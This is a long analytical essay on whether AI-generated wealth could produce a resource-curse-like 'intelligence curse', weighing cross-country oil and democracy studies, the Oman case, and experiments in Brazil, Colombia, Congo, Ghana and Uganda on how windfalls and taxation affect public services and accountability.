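Most countries have neither leading AI companies nor much of the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) reported that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Irwin, Wu and Barez (*Position*, 2026) use the term "Compute South" for countries that have to rent advanced chips from the few that have them.

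Suppose a country's call centres earn 100 from foreign clients and pay 80 of it in wages, which the government taxes at 25%. If the clients switch to an American AI service, the government loses 20 in wage tax and has no new income to tax. It loses less if local companies automate the work themselves. If they replace the 80 in wages with AI that costs 30, their profits rise by 50. A 20% tax on that extra profit brings in 10, half of the lost wage tax.

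This is a loss of revenue, not a resource curse. The government becomes poorer and depends even more on the taxpayers it has left. It might still gain from educating them but lack the money to build schools. Patients at a closed clinic couldn't tell whether the government had stopped needing them or had run out of money. But the remedies would differ, because an election can replace leaders who neglect the public but can't create a tax base.

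Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use that would go to the customer's country. It could help, but it would apply only to final consumers, so a company that bought foreign AI to replace its bookkeepers wouldn't pay it. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own machines, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem. Cheap open-weight models would still help these countries, because local businesses would keep more of the savings instead of paying them to a foreign AI company.

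Richer countries might send aid to compensate countries that lose their tax base to AI. But aid to a government is a rent from abroad, and in selectorate theory it has the same effects as oil money. The compensation could therefore cause something like the resource curse.

### Which findings about oil should carry over

Evidence about oil income should apply best to a government that owns its AI or can easily seize it, sells much of the output abroad, and relies on a small group of supporters. If oil money helps such governments resist demands for reform, AI money probably would too, because the source of the money makes little difference to them.

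Findings about taxation and representation should apply to AI income only where governments stop taxing their people. If competition kept AI profits low, governments would still have to tax households and ordinary businesses, so evidence from countries with almost no taxes would be a poor guide. Evidence that oil exports damage other industries by raising the currency's value is relevant only to countries that export a lot of AI, or the chips and energy for it.

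Studies of oil booms and busts could be useful to any government that relied on AI companies' profits, although the causes would be different. Oil income depends on the world price and on how long the fields last, whereas AI income could fall if a rival released a better model. If a country's lead might last only a few months, its government has more reason than Saudi Arabia's to keep other sources of income, including taxes from a population that can earn a living.

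## What comparisons of oil-rich countries show

The intelligence curse is mainly about schools and clinics, but researchers have studied oil's effect on democracy much more than its effect on either. The research on democracy is still relevant because people whose work no longer brought in tax would depend on their votes to protect public services.

### Oil and democracy across countries

Scholars of the Middle East had long argued that oil money helps dictators stay in power. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured each country's exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of national output, and scored its democracy from 0 to 10. He estimated how these exports affected the score five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country already was.

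The estimated effect was large. Fuel exports were worth about 45% of national output in Angola and Kuwait in the mid-1990s, and relying on oil this heavily would lower a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower scores. That fits the rentier theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers.

Ross's equation also implies that oil does more harm in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its score would fall by 0.93 if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. This fits Norway and Britain, where oil has done no visible harm. But the difference follows from how Ross entered income into the equation, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that rich countries are safe.

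Ross's result depends heavily on differences between countries. He reports in a footnote that when he compared countries only with their own past, fuel exports no longer had a statistically significant effect.

### Why following one country can give a different answer

Differences in religion, neighbours or history, rather than oil, might explain why Portugal became a democracy and Saudi Arabia did not. Researchers can control for all lasting differences between countries by comparing each country only with its own past, a method called country fixed effects. If oil harms democracy, a country's democracy score should fall as its oil income rises.

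This method can detect an effect only where oil income changes a good deal. Kuwait exported oil throughout the years Ross studied, so its record can't show what it would have been like without oil. Oil might also work by keeping a dictatorship in place, and the method would miss that effect because the country's score wouldn't change.

In 2011 the political scientists Haber and Menaldo compared resource income and democracy using records going back to 1800. They charted 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Higher resource income went with less democracy in eight of them and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no sign of a resource curse in statistical models that controlled for lasting differences between countries.

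Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They object that the country-by-country charts have no comparison group. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. Someone who looked only at the oil state would conclude that oil was harmless or even helpful, but the comparison suggests that its score would have been 25 points higher without oil. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when oil states became somewhat more democratic and other countries became much more so.

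Andersen and Ross also argue that most of the two centuries are uninformative. No country produced any oil before 1860. Only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

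Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with oil. The ratio rises to five if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as oil producers.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984, and they say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. Six of the eleven long-standing producers they chart are in the Middle East, which largely missed the worldwide wave of democratisation, though their models allow for the spread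 of democracy within regions.

If they are right, the effect on democracy depends on who receives the money. Oil had little visible effect while private companies kept most of the rent, and private companies now receive most of the income from AI. By this reasoning, AI income would start to have the same effect as oil income once governments collected a lot of it. But the oil companies were mostly foreign, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when the owners of a very profitable industry live in the country and pay for its election campaigns.

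### The wider evidence on democracy

Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier research and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss. The link varied considerably across regions and between countries with different institutions. The analysis covered 246 estimates from 29 studies, according to Ross (2015) in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*. Pooling estimates reduces the influence of any one odd result, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the studies share.

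Cause and effect could run the other way, because a dictator who is short of money might pump more oil. Ross's review gives good evidence against this. Oil companies avoid badly governed countries, and rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. Dictatorships should therefore appear to have less oil than they do, which would make any resource curse look weaker than it is.

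The review also reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy between 1960 and 2008. Not everyone accepts that oil is the reason. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several methods to follow countries over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and political freedom.

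Most research supports the claim that oil helps dictatorships survive. It is much less clear whether oil can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, which is the more important question for people in rich democracies who worry about AI. Some studies in Ross's review found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no effect, and a few found that it helped rich democracies with strong institutions but harmed weaker ones.

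### Countries that were already democratic

Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019) as evidence that established democracies can avoid the harm. The paper compares each of 12 oil-producing countries with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries without large oil discoveries that had a similar record beforehand. The synthetic control for Colombia, for example, is 88% Spain, with small amounts of Zambia, Tanzania and Nepal.

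Six of the 12 ended up less democratic than their stand-ins: Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Kazakhstan, Sudan and Vietnam. Brazil fell behind but caught up after about ten years, and the results for Mexico and Tunisia were unclear. Gabon became more democratic than its stand-in, but only after protests had forced political reforms. India and Colombia, the only two that were highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

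Drago and Laine are wrong to summarise this as most states becoming less democratic after discovering oil. Masi and Ricciuti measure change from the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds decline, and a country might already have been producing oil for years by then. And many of the countries didn't become less democratic than they had been. Vietnam stayed at −7 on a scale from −10 to 10 while its stand-in rose to about 6 over thirty years.

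The encouraging result for democracies therefore rests on India and Colombia, and neither government gets most of its revenue from oil. Both also scored slightly below their stand-ins, though the gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance. Norway fits the same pattern, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and now saves much of the money in a fund, but it wasn't among the 12 countries. It is plausible that strong democracies are safe, but these cases are weak evidence for it.

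### Schools, health and the problem of income

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) find surprisingly little research on how resource wealth affects public services. Most of the studies they list found that it had harmful effects. Gylfason reported in 2001 that countries with more resource wealth spent less on education and sent fewer children to secondary school. In 2017, Hong found that they spent less on education and health, and Wigley found that they had worse child mortality.

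Eibl and Hertog warn that most of these studies compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Because oil raises a country's income, sometimes enormously, this comparison can make oil look harmful even when it has helped. Suppose a country with an income of $2,000 per person has 40% of its teenagers in secondary school. It finds oil, its income rises to $10,000, and enrolment rises to 55%. If enrolment is 80% in other countries with an income of $10,000, oil will appear to have lowered enrolment by 25 percentage points, although enrolment rose by 15 points after the country found oil.

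A few studies avoid the problem by controlling only for factors that predate the oil. Two of them, Pineda and Rodríguez (2010) and Cotet and Tsui (2013), found that oil improved health and education on average.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because the studies compare different things. The pessimistic studies suggest that oil money does less for people than the same income earned in other ways, while the optimistic ones suggest that people are still better off with the oil than without it. For AI, the optimistic studies are evidence against Drago's original prediction that nearly everyone would be poor, but not against the weaker claim that governments would do much less for people than they could afford. The pessimistic studies give that weaker claim some support.

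Ahmadov's results suggest that oil may have held back democracy indirectly by harming education. A government that neglected schools might therefore face weaker demands for better ones later. Oil did not seem to hold back democracy by lowering incomes or slowing the growth of cities.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

An average effect can hide large differences between countries. Eibl and Hertog illustrate this with two dictatorships that were both very poor in the 1970s and each received slightly more than $8,000 of resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014.

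| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman (child mortality) | Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Fall | 94% | 59% |
| Regional average for comparison | 32 | 89 |

One column gives child mortality, which usually means deaths before the age of five, and the other gives infant mortality, which means deaths before the first birthday. Child mortality can't be lower than infant mortality, so if the labels are right, the gap in 2010 was even wider than it looks. But 263 infant deaths per 1,000 births would be extraordinarily high, so Eibl and Hertog may have meant child mortality for both countries.

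A bigger problem with the comparison is that Oman and Equatorial Guinea began receiving oil money at different times. Andersen and Ross count Oman among the significant oil producers of 1970 but not Equatorial Guinea, where the boom began only in the 1990s. Oman therefore had more than twenty extra years to spend oil money on clinics. Even so, Equatorial Guinea had been rich in oil for over a decade by 2010, and its death rate was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, where most governments had far less money. Most of its people were still extremely poor, and a small group around the president controlled the oil income.

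### Why Oman built schools

Eibl and Hertog begin with the pessimistic view that a ruler with oil gains little from educating people and may fear what educated people would do. They therefore expect such rulers to keep most of the money for a small group, unless an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Other threats would not have this effect. Riots soon pass, and a ruler can buy off a rival general with a share of the money. Separatists want their own state, so better clinics across the country are unlikely to satisfy them.

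The same threat should have less effect in a country without oil, because the government may be unable to afford both soldiers and schools. If it has 100 to spend and needs 80 for the army, it has little left for anything else, whereas an oil-rich government with 300 can spend 120 on the army and still build schools.

Oman's history fits this theory quite well. Oil money began to arrive in the mid-1960s, when most Omanis couldn't read, but Sultan Said refused to share it. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In the 1968 budget, 75% of spending went to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

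A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and declared that they would liberate all of Oman and its neighbours. Their main complaint was that the country remained poor while its oil income grew. Another group began organising elsewhere in Oman in 1969 and attacked the armed forces there in 1970. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

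Within days, Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled in 1971 but was only 92% of revenue. Defence spending also kept growing, and in 1975 defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget. British diplomats reported that the new services were persuading some rebels to change sides, and by 1976 the government had won the war.

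Eibl and Hertog rely on confidential British records, which are good evidence that both Qaboos and the British saw development as a way to prevent a revolution. But Said faced the same rebels for five years, with growing oil income, and still put most of the budget into defence and very little into schools or clinics. The threat changed public spending only after Qaboos replaced him. Oman might have developed differently with a more stubborn heir or a less influential British government. Eibl and Hertog accept that the British role and the family rivalry make the case unusual, but they report that other Arabian monarchies also expanded welfare under threat, including some without a coup or a colonial power.

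### The same test in other countries

To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Eibl and Hertog used a database in which experts rate how serious a threat each country faces from movements that want to change its system of government. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 of oil rents per person. For each threatened country, they used the records of unthreatened countries to estimate what would have happened without the threat. The table gives their estimates of the average difference over the next 15 years for movements that wanted to take over the central government.

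| Outcome | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment | +15.0 percentage points (9 countries) | −0.5 (13 countries) |
| Primary school enrolment | +9.7 percentage points (7 countries) | −5.9 (8 countries) |
| Equal access to health care, on a scale of 0 to 4 | +0.25 (14 countries) | −0.01 (16 countries) |
| Equal access to education, on a scale of 0 to 4 | +0.22 (16 countries) | −0.09 (16 countries) |

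The rise in secondary enrolment is large, but the improvements in access are only about a sixteenth of the full scale. Separatist movements had no consistent effect. The benefit seems to come only from left-wing movements, perhaps because they demand redistribution and religious or fascist movements often don't, though Eibl and Hertog had too few religious and fascist cases to be sure.

They found no similar effect for income from other minerals or foreign aid. Those sums were much smaller, which makes an effect harder to detect. Still, the missing effect is a reason to be cautious about assuming that money from AI would work the same way as money from oil.

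Threatened governments also became more repressive, whether or not they had oil. Those with oil tended to expand welfare while also using more violence against their opponents. People in these countries got better schools and clinics, but the state was not generally more capable and was no better at regulating the economy.

Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that oil-rich rulers will neglect their people by default, and use it to explain why many rentier states do so badly. For anyone worried about AI, this expectation is the weakest part of Eibl and Hertog's study, because they didn't test it. They say their method can't establish whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil. They do show that threats were followed by better services. The claim that oil-rich rulers normally neglect their people when they face no threat still rests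 on theory, on cases such as Equatorial Guinea, and on the disputed studies of averages.

### Drago and Laine's three objections

Oman's ruler looked after people whose work he didn't need for revenue, which may be reassuring. Drago and Laine reply first that this doesn't break the curse, because the incentive to neglect people remains. They are right about the financial incentive. But Norway's government can also live partly on oil, and they say that Norway broke the curse through good governance. People benefit from a working clinic whatever the government's reasons for providing it, so if pressure from voters counts as a way to break the curse, pressure from rebels should count too, even though it is far more dangerous and less reliable.

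They also expect such concessions to be unstable, because a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed. The evidence mostly contradicts this. Left-wing movements had almost disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, but its government kept providing generous services for decades. In the wider sample, most of the improvements grew over the 15 years after a threat appeared. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes are hard to withdraw because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around.

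This stability is especially relevant to AI because rich countries would enter an AI economy with large school systems, hospitals and pensions already in place, whereas Oman had three schools when the rebels threatened its government. For rich countries, the important question is whether a government would dismantle services that people are used to. Oman suggests that even a dictator may not, but its rulers never had an easy and certain way to crush the protests that cuts might cause.

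Drago and Laine's last objection is that AI would let governments detect nearly every serious threat and put down any uprising. This is their best objection because it follows from Eibl and Hertog's own theory. If rulers build welfare states because they fear revolution, rulers who have nothing to fear won't build them. Said spent three-quarters of his budget on defence and was still losing ground in Dhofar. With reliable surveillance and armed drones, he might have won, and Oman might have continued to have just three schools.

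If AI really does make revolt hopeless, the objection holds for dictatorships, even though the people who removed Said came from inside the palace, where drones aimed at rebels would not have protected him. Qaboos and the British acted largely because they expected a revolution, and they would have had less reason to act without that fear.

### Few countries, and none without workers

Each estimate in the table comes from between seven and 16 threatened oil states, so two or three unusual countries could change it noticeably. The oil states also differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Many are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that faced the same Arab nationalist movements and could copy each other's responses. Eibl and Hertog repeated their tests without the Middle East, and again with only the first country in each region to face a threat. Most results held, but the one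 for equal access to education didn't hold under every change they made to the models.

Threats don't appear at random either. People may be more likely to join a rebellion where public services are bad, as they did in Oman. Eibl and Hertog argue that this would make improvements harder to find, because services would have been getting worse before the threat appeared. Their reply is fair, but a country with very bad services also has more room to improve.

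The most important difference between these countries and the AI scenario is that people's work was still valuable in all of them. The small Gulf monarchies come closest to a state that can do without its citizens' work, because foreigners hold most private-sector jobs there. These governments provide their citizens with free schooling and health care, even though they have little financial reason to school children when they can hire trained adults from abroad. The foreign workers, who keep the economy running, get much less and can be sent home when their jobs end.

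Gulf states give more to their citizens than to foreign workers, even though their economies need the citizens less. This fits poorly with the claim that governments invest in people mainly for the revenue. It fits the political explanation better, because Gulf rulers have more to fear from unhappy citizens than from foreigners they can deport. But these states still depend on human workers, so we can't infer from them how a government would treat its citizens if it needed nobody's work.

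## What studies of windfalls and taxes show

Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ in many ways besides the dates of their oil booms, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap between their clinics was due to oil. Towns within one country are more alike because they share a constitution, a currency and a national government. Sometimes the main difference between two towns is that one has received a windfall, meaning public revenue that doesn't come from taxing residents, such as oil royalties or grants.

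In a natural experiment, researchers look for an accident of law, geography or timing that gave some towns extra money. A mayor doesn't choose whether there is oil nearby, so a town's oil income probably isn't a result of how well the mayor governs. In a field or survey experiment, researchers choose at random who receives a tax demand, or who hears that public money comes from oil. In either case, if the groups then behave differently, the money, tax demand or message is probably the cause. But researchers can study only the changes that accident or their own budgets allow, and these are tiny compared with a whole country's switch from taxes to oil.

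### Two ways a windfall could do harm

Rulers who don't need a productive population may stop investing in it. Separately, citizens who don't pay for the government may watch it less closely, so officials can waste or steal more. Drago and Laine's argument relies mainly on the first effect, but both can occur in an oil state, so bad schools there could be evidence of either.

After AGI, publishing the budget won't help much if rulers neglect people because they don't need them, but it might if the problem is weak scrutiny. Scrutiny might not even weaken, because people who lived on government payments would have good reason to care where the money went.

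None of the studies in this section tests the effect of need directly, because residents' work kept its value, as it did in the oil states. A direct test would require that work to lose value while the government still had plenty of money. The experiments on citizens test scrutiny. The studies of local governments show what officials do with money that residents didn't pay, but not why. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, add that the results might come from the size or predictability of the revenue instead of its source.

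### What Brazilian mayors did with extra money

Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, pays royalties to municipalities that have oil. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares municipalities with different oil output to find out where the money went. Municipalities with more oil had more revenue and reported spending correspondingly more on public goods and services. But surveys and administrative records showed that welfare payments, public services, infrastructure and household incomes rose by less than the reported spending implied, if they rose at all.

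Mayors probably stole some of the missing money. An earlier version of the paper, Caselli and Michaels (2009), used news reports and federal police data to show that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity linked to mayors. But reporters and police may look harder at a town hall that has suddenly become rich, so allegations could rise faster than theft. The gap between reported spending and actual services is better evidence that residents didn't get the full benefit of the money, because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting theft. It also includes legal waste, such as overpriced buildings and unnecessary jobs for supporters.

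Federal grants had a similar effect. Brazil's federal government gives each municipality a sum that jumps when its population passes certain thresholds. If a threshold were 10,000, a town with 10,050 people would get more than one with 9,950, although the two would be alike in most other ways. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, compared towns near these thresholds. Larger transfers led to more observed corruption and less-educated candidates for mayor. Todesco, summarising an earlier version of the paper for Bocconi University, reports that incumbents were also more likely to win re-election, even when they stole more.

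This can happen when voters don't know how much money the government has. Suppose voters will re-elect a mayor who provides services worth 60. With a budget of 70, the mayor can take 10 and still win. If a grant raises the budget to 80 and voters don't hear about it, the mayor can take 15 and provide services worth 65. The voters are better off than before and may reward the mayor for it, although the mayor has taken half of the grant. Scrutiny fails in this example even though the mayor needs their votes as much as before.

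These grants are a windfall only for the towns that receive them, since other Brazilians paid the taxes that fund them. The results are therefore relevant wherever one level of government collects money and another spends it. That could include a national government that taxed AI companies and passed the proceeds to its cities.

### Tax money bought more

Windfalls might achieve little because local governments waste all their money, whatever its source. Researchers can test this by looking at how the same kind of government spends extra tax revenue. In *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, Gadenne (2017) studied a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities collect their own taxes. Municipalities joined in different years, so Gadenne could compare those that had joined with those that hadn't yet. Local tax revenue rose, and municipalities used the extra money to provide more and better school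 infrastructure. Extra grants that they could spend just as freely brought no such improvement.

In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) found a similar contrast in Colombia. When officials update the register of property values, owners' tax bills go up even if the mayor has done nothing. Martínez compared the extra property tax with extra oil royalties in the same municipalities. The property tax improved local public services, while royalties had no effect on them, according to Alvarado and colleagues, who cite the study's revised 2023 version.

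Residents in both countries had to pay for the improvements. If a town raised 100 more in tax and spent all of it on classrooms, its schools would be better, but its households would have 100 less. The studies show that governments used tax money better than windfalls, but residents might still be happier with a windfall, since they didn't have to pay for it and some of it reached them.

The school results also count against the idea that governments invest in people mainly for the revenue. Income tax is federal in Brazil, so a municipality gets little of the extra tax that a better-educated pupil later pays, and the mayor will have left office long before the pupil starts work. Municipalities still spent the new tax revenue on schools, which pressure from voters explains better than a financial return does.

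Whether windfalls make people worse off depends on whether they add to taxes or replace them. Suppose a town collects 100 in tax and provides residents with services worth 60. It then receives a windfall of 50, of which only 5 reaches residents. If the town keeps collecting the full tax, services rise from 60 to 65. If the windfall replaces half the tax, the remaining 50 in tax buys services worth 30, and the 5 from the windfall brings the total to 35. The studies in Brazil and Colombia measured windfalls that added to taxes. AI income would do much more damage if it replaced taxes on wages, assuming governments treated it like oil royalties and each unit of tax bought as much as the last. This calculation is the best reason to take the local evidence seriously, but nobody has tested it on a government that lost most of its tax base.

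### Permanent money and competent officials

Some of the difference between how mayors spend taxes and royalties could reflect how long each source of money was likely to last, rather than who paid it. A new school needs teachers for decades. If oil royalties are 50 this year and might be 20 next year, a cautious mayor won't hire teachers whose salaries total 40. An update to the property register raises revenue for many years, so the mayor can hire them. Income from AI could be just as unstable as oil income, so schools could still suffer if this explanation is right, but a savings fund might solve the problem without changing who pays tax.

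Competence could also explain part of the difference. A programme that improves tax collection may bring in better records, computers and trained staff, which also help a town build schools. Mayors who join early may also be keener on reform. Gadenne's comparison over time accounts for lasting differences between towns, but it can't rule out that a new, more energetic mayor both joined the programme and built the schools. Martínez's design is less open to this objection, because the mayor doesn't cause the update.

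Some towns receive royalties without neglecting their own tax collection, a harm that people expect from such windfalls. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023) followed 1,078 Colombian municipalities from 2006 to 2017, during which the country made a major reform to how it shares out royalties. Municipalities with more efficient administrations made a greater effort to collect taxes. That fits the view that windfalls do most damage where government is already weak, though an efficient administration would probably collect more tax with or without royalties.

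### When a city began to tax its residents

In 2015, the Democratic Republic of the Congo split its provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a territory rich in diamonds. Its revenue fell by 40%, according to its finance minister. The governor responded by trying to collect property tax from ordinary residents, most of whom had never received a formal tax demand. One case is weak evidence, but this one fits the argument that rulers need their people more when they lose a windfall.

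Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, turned the campaign into an experiment. Collectors visited 253 randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of the city's 431 and asked most owners for about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. Violence later kept researchers out of one district, which left 356 neighbourhoods to compare. The government then held public meetings about taxes and spending, and residents could leave anonymous evaluations of the government in a box in the city centre.

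| | Untaxed neighbourhoods | Taxed neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the property tax | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Attended a meeting | 17% | 21.5% |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Did at least one of the two | 16% | 21% |
| Did both | 3.5% | 6.2% |

(The figures for meetings alone cover only people who received an invitation before insecurity in the city put an end to the meetings.)

Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time, so the result is more convincing than survey answers from people who only say they would complain. The effect showed no sign of fading over the period Weigel could observe, which averaged eight months.

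Still, 79% of people in the taxed neighbourhoods took no part, while 16% of those in the untaxed neighbourhoods did. Taxation increased existing scrutiny by almost a third. Weigel measured what citizens did and believed, but not whether the government went on to provide better services. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods came to think that the provincial government had more responsibility for public services, but not that it had become more able to provide them.

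### Paying, bargaining and knowing

People who paid the tax in Kananga were no more likely to take part than people on the register who hadn't paid. This counts against the idea that citizens watch the government because it has their money. Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best. Most comments at the meetings were demands for public goods or a greater say in politics in return for paying in future. One resident complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" People who had already paid couldn't threaten to withhold the tax, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation. The campaign also seems to have convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought, which would make lobbying it more worthwhile.

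This resembles Bates and Lien's example of the king and the wool merchant, though the sum at stake for residents of Kananga was only two dollars. People would lose this leverage if their government stopped taxing them. Some scholars doubt that it matters much today. Alvarado and colleagues cite Herb's argument that tax bargaining mattered only in medieval and early modern Europe, where assemblies helped to collect taxes and could negotiate as a group.

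In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) studied public scrutiny through an awareness campaign that reached 1,863 people in a poor district of Indonesia. The experiment varied whether people thought of public money as tax or as a windfall, and how much budget information they received. According to Alvarado and colleagues, people in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget. They were also more willing to punish leaders, but only if they had received little information. Neither group took part in politics more than the other, and the tax group showed no sign of feeling more powerful.

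Among people who received fuller information about the budget, those who thought of the money as a windfall were just as intolerant of misuse as those who thought of it as taxes. If this holds elsewhere, a government could keep much of the public's scrutiny by publishing what it receives from AI companies and what it spends, even if few people paid tax. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that researchers who reran the analysis in 2022 with Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims. They confirmed most of the calculations but did not repeat the experiment on new people.

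*Accountability and taxation* used a more artificial experiment to investigate what makes tax money feel different. People demanded more accountability when they had both earned the money and held it before the leader took it. Recipients of a basic income would hold the money before the government taxed any of it back, but they wouldn't have earned it, so taxing it might not make them watch the government more closely. However, the experiment involved small sums in a simple game, and someone who needed the payment to buy food might feel differently.

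### No difference in Ghana and Uganda

Larger experiments found much smaller effects. In *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues told representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans about a real sum their government expected to receive. The sum was the same for everyone, but some people heard that it would come from taxes and others from oil or foreign aid. They could then sign a petition against corruption, send a supportive text message or donate money to a group that promotes good government.

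Around half of the participants signed or donated, and those who heard about taxes were no more likely to do so. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large difference. In a similar experiment, more than 500 members of the two parliaments also saw no difference between taxes, oil and aid. Their views matter because politicians might restrain themselves if they expected taxpayers to be stricter. In six further experiments in the same two countries, de la Cuesta and Milner compared aid with oil and found no sign that aid led citizens to demand more accountability.

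These results don't necessarily contradict those from Kananga, where a collector came to the door, wrote a number on the wall and asked for cash. In Ghana and Uganda, people only heard a sentence about where public money came from, and their taxes were the same whichever sentence they heard. Being asked to pay could make people more demanding even if a reminder about taxes does not. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests two other reasons for the result. People in these countries feel strongly that all public money, including oil money, belongs to them, and they pay much of their tax through value-added tax (VAT), which is easy to overlook.

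### Feeling that public money is one's own

*Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, tested whether this feeling of ownership affects what people do. One player, the leader, divided money between themselves and a group fund. Another, the citizen, could pay to punish the leader for giving too little. Citizens punished more when the researchers told them that part of the fund belonged to them. The message had this effect for oil and aid money as well as taxes, and it made citizens about as demanding over windfalls as over taxes.

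Leaders can try to weaken citizens' sense that the revenue belongs to them, too. De la Cuesta and colleagues note that Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil reserves "my oil". An official who described AI revenue as a gift from a generous company or ruler would be doing the same.

The effect looks weaker outside the laboratory. *Owning It* also included a national survey in Uganda, and its abstract reports that a stronger sense of ownership significantly increased pressure on leaders. But Alvarado and colleagues say that it had no significant effect on how the full sample acted, and that it increased action only among people who felt they had little political influence.

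In their own experiment, in Peruvian villages that receive money from mining, the messages slightly raised people's sense of ownership, but only for taxes and only among people who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. People who felt more ownership said they were more likely to monitor the local government, but they didn't become more willing to take part in politics or punish leaders. Giving villagers a share of mining revenue on paper may therefore do little to make them act like owners.

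Alvarado and colleagues also found that, among people who contacted the mayor, those told that the budget came from local taxes were more likely to request favours for themselves than those told that it came from mining. Some taxpayers may just want something back for their money, and a mayor could satisfy them with jobs and favours without improving anything for everyone else. Most theories assume instead that taxpayers will use their influence to demand schools and clean government.

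### Taxes that people don't notice

The kind of tax may matter as much as the amount. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, ran laboratory games in Uganda with an income tax (a direct tax) and a tax on purchases (an indirect tax). When both taxes were obvious, each made players more willing to punish a bad leader. The purchase tax had a considerably smaller effect when it was harder to see. The researchers also compared 195 countries between 1980 and 2018, and found that higher direct taxes were associated with less corruption, while indirect taxes had little association with it. This may simply be because well-run countries are better at collecting income tax.

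If AI replaced much paid work, income tax revenue would shrink first. Households would still spend money from savings, dividends or government payments, and would pay VAT on almost everything they bought. But because VAT is included in prices, most people might no longer think of themselves as taxpayers. By this reasoning, public scrutiny of government could weaken well before governments stopped depending on households for money.

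Evidence from rich democracies is somewhat reassuring. De la Cuesta and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of Americans and 43% of Britons pay no income tax. Many of them are pensioners, who still vote to protect their pensions. This supports the idea that people scrutinise a government when they depend on it for money as well as when they fund it, though pensioners also believe they earned their pensions by working.

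### Mayors, small sums and short periods

A Brazilian mayor with oil money still faces federal police, federal courts and elections that the mayor can't cancel. The local studies therefore can't show whether a windfall would lead a national government to end elections or build up a secret police force, the danger that comparisons of oil states point to. Federal oversight may also have limited how much mayors could steal, so a national ruler might steal more with the same income. But the national press watches a president more closely than it watches the mayor of a small town.

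The sums in these studies are also small. Property tax brought in just under 5% of revenue in Kananga's province even after the campaign, and the experiments in Ghana and Uganda didn't change anyone's tax bill. People who hardly notice where one sum in the budget comes from might notice if AI companies supplied most of the budget. They could lose interest in a government that they no longer paid for, or become much more interested in one that had a great deal of money to give away.

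The longest gap between tax collection and measurement in Kananga was about 13 months, whereas the intelligence curse would develop over decades. ICTD, a research centre that studies tax in developing countries, points out that the campaign was most residents' first encounter with the property tax, and that participation might fall again as they got used to it. If so, paying tax regularly may add less to public scrutiny of government in rich countries than the Kananga experiment suggests, and scrutiny there would fall less when people stopped paying.

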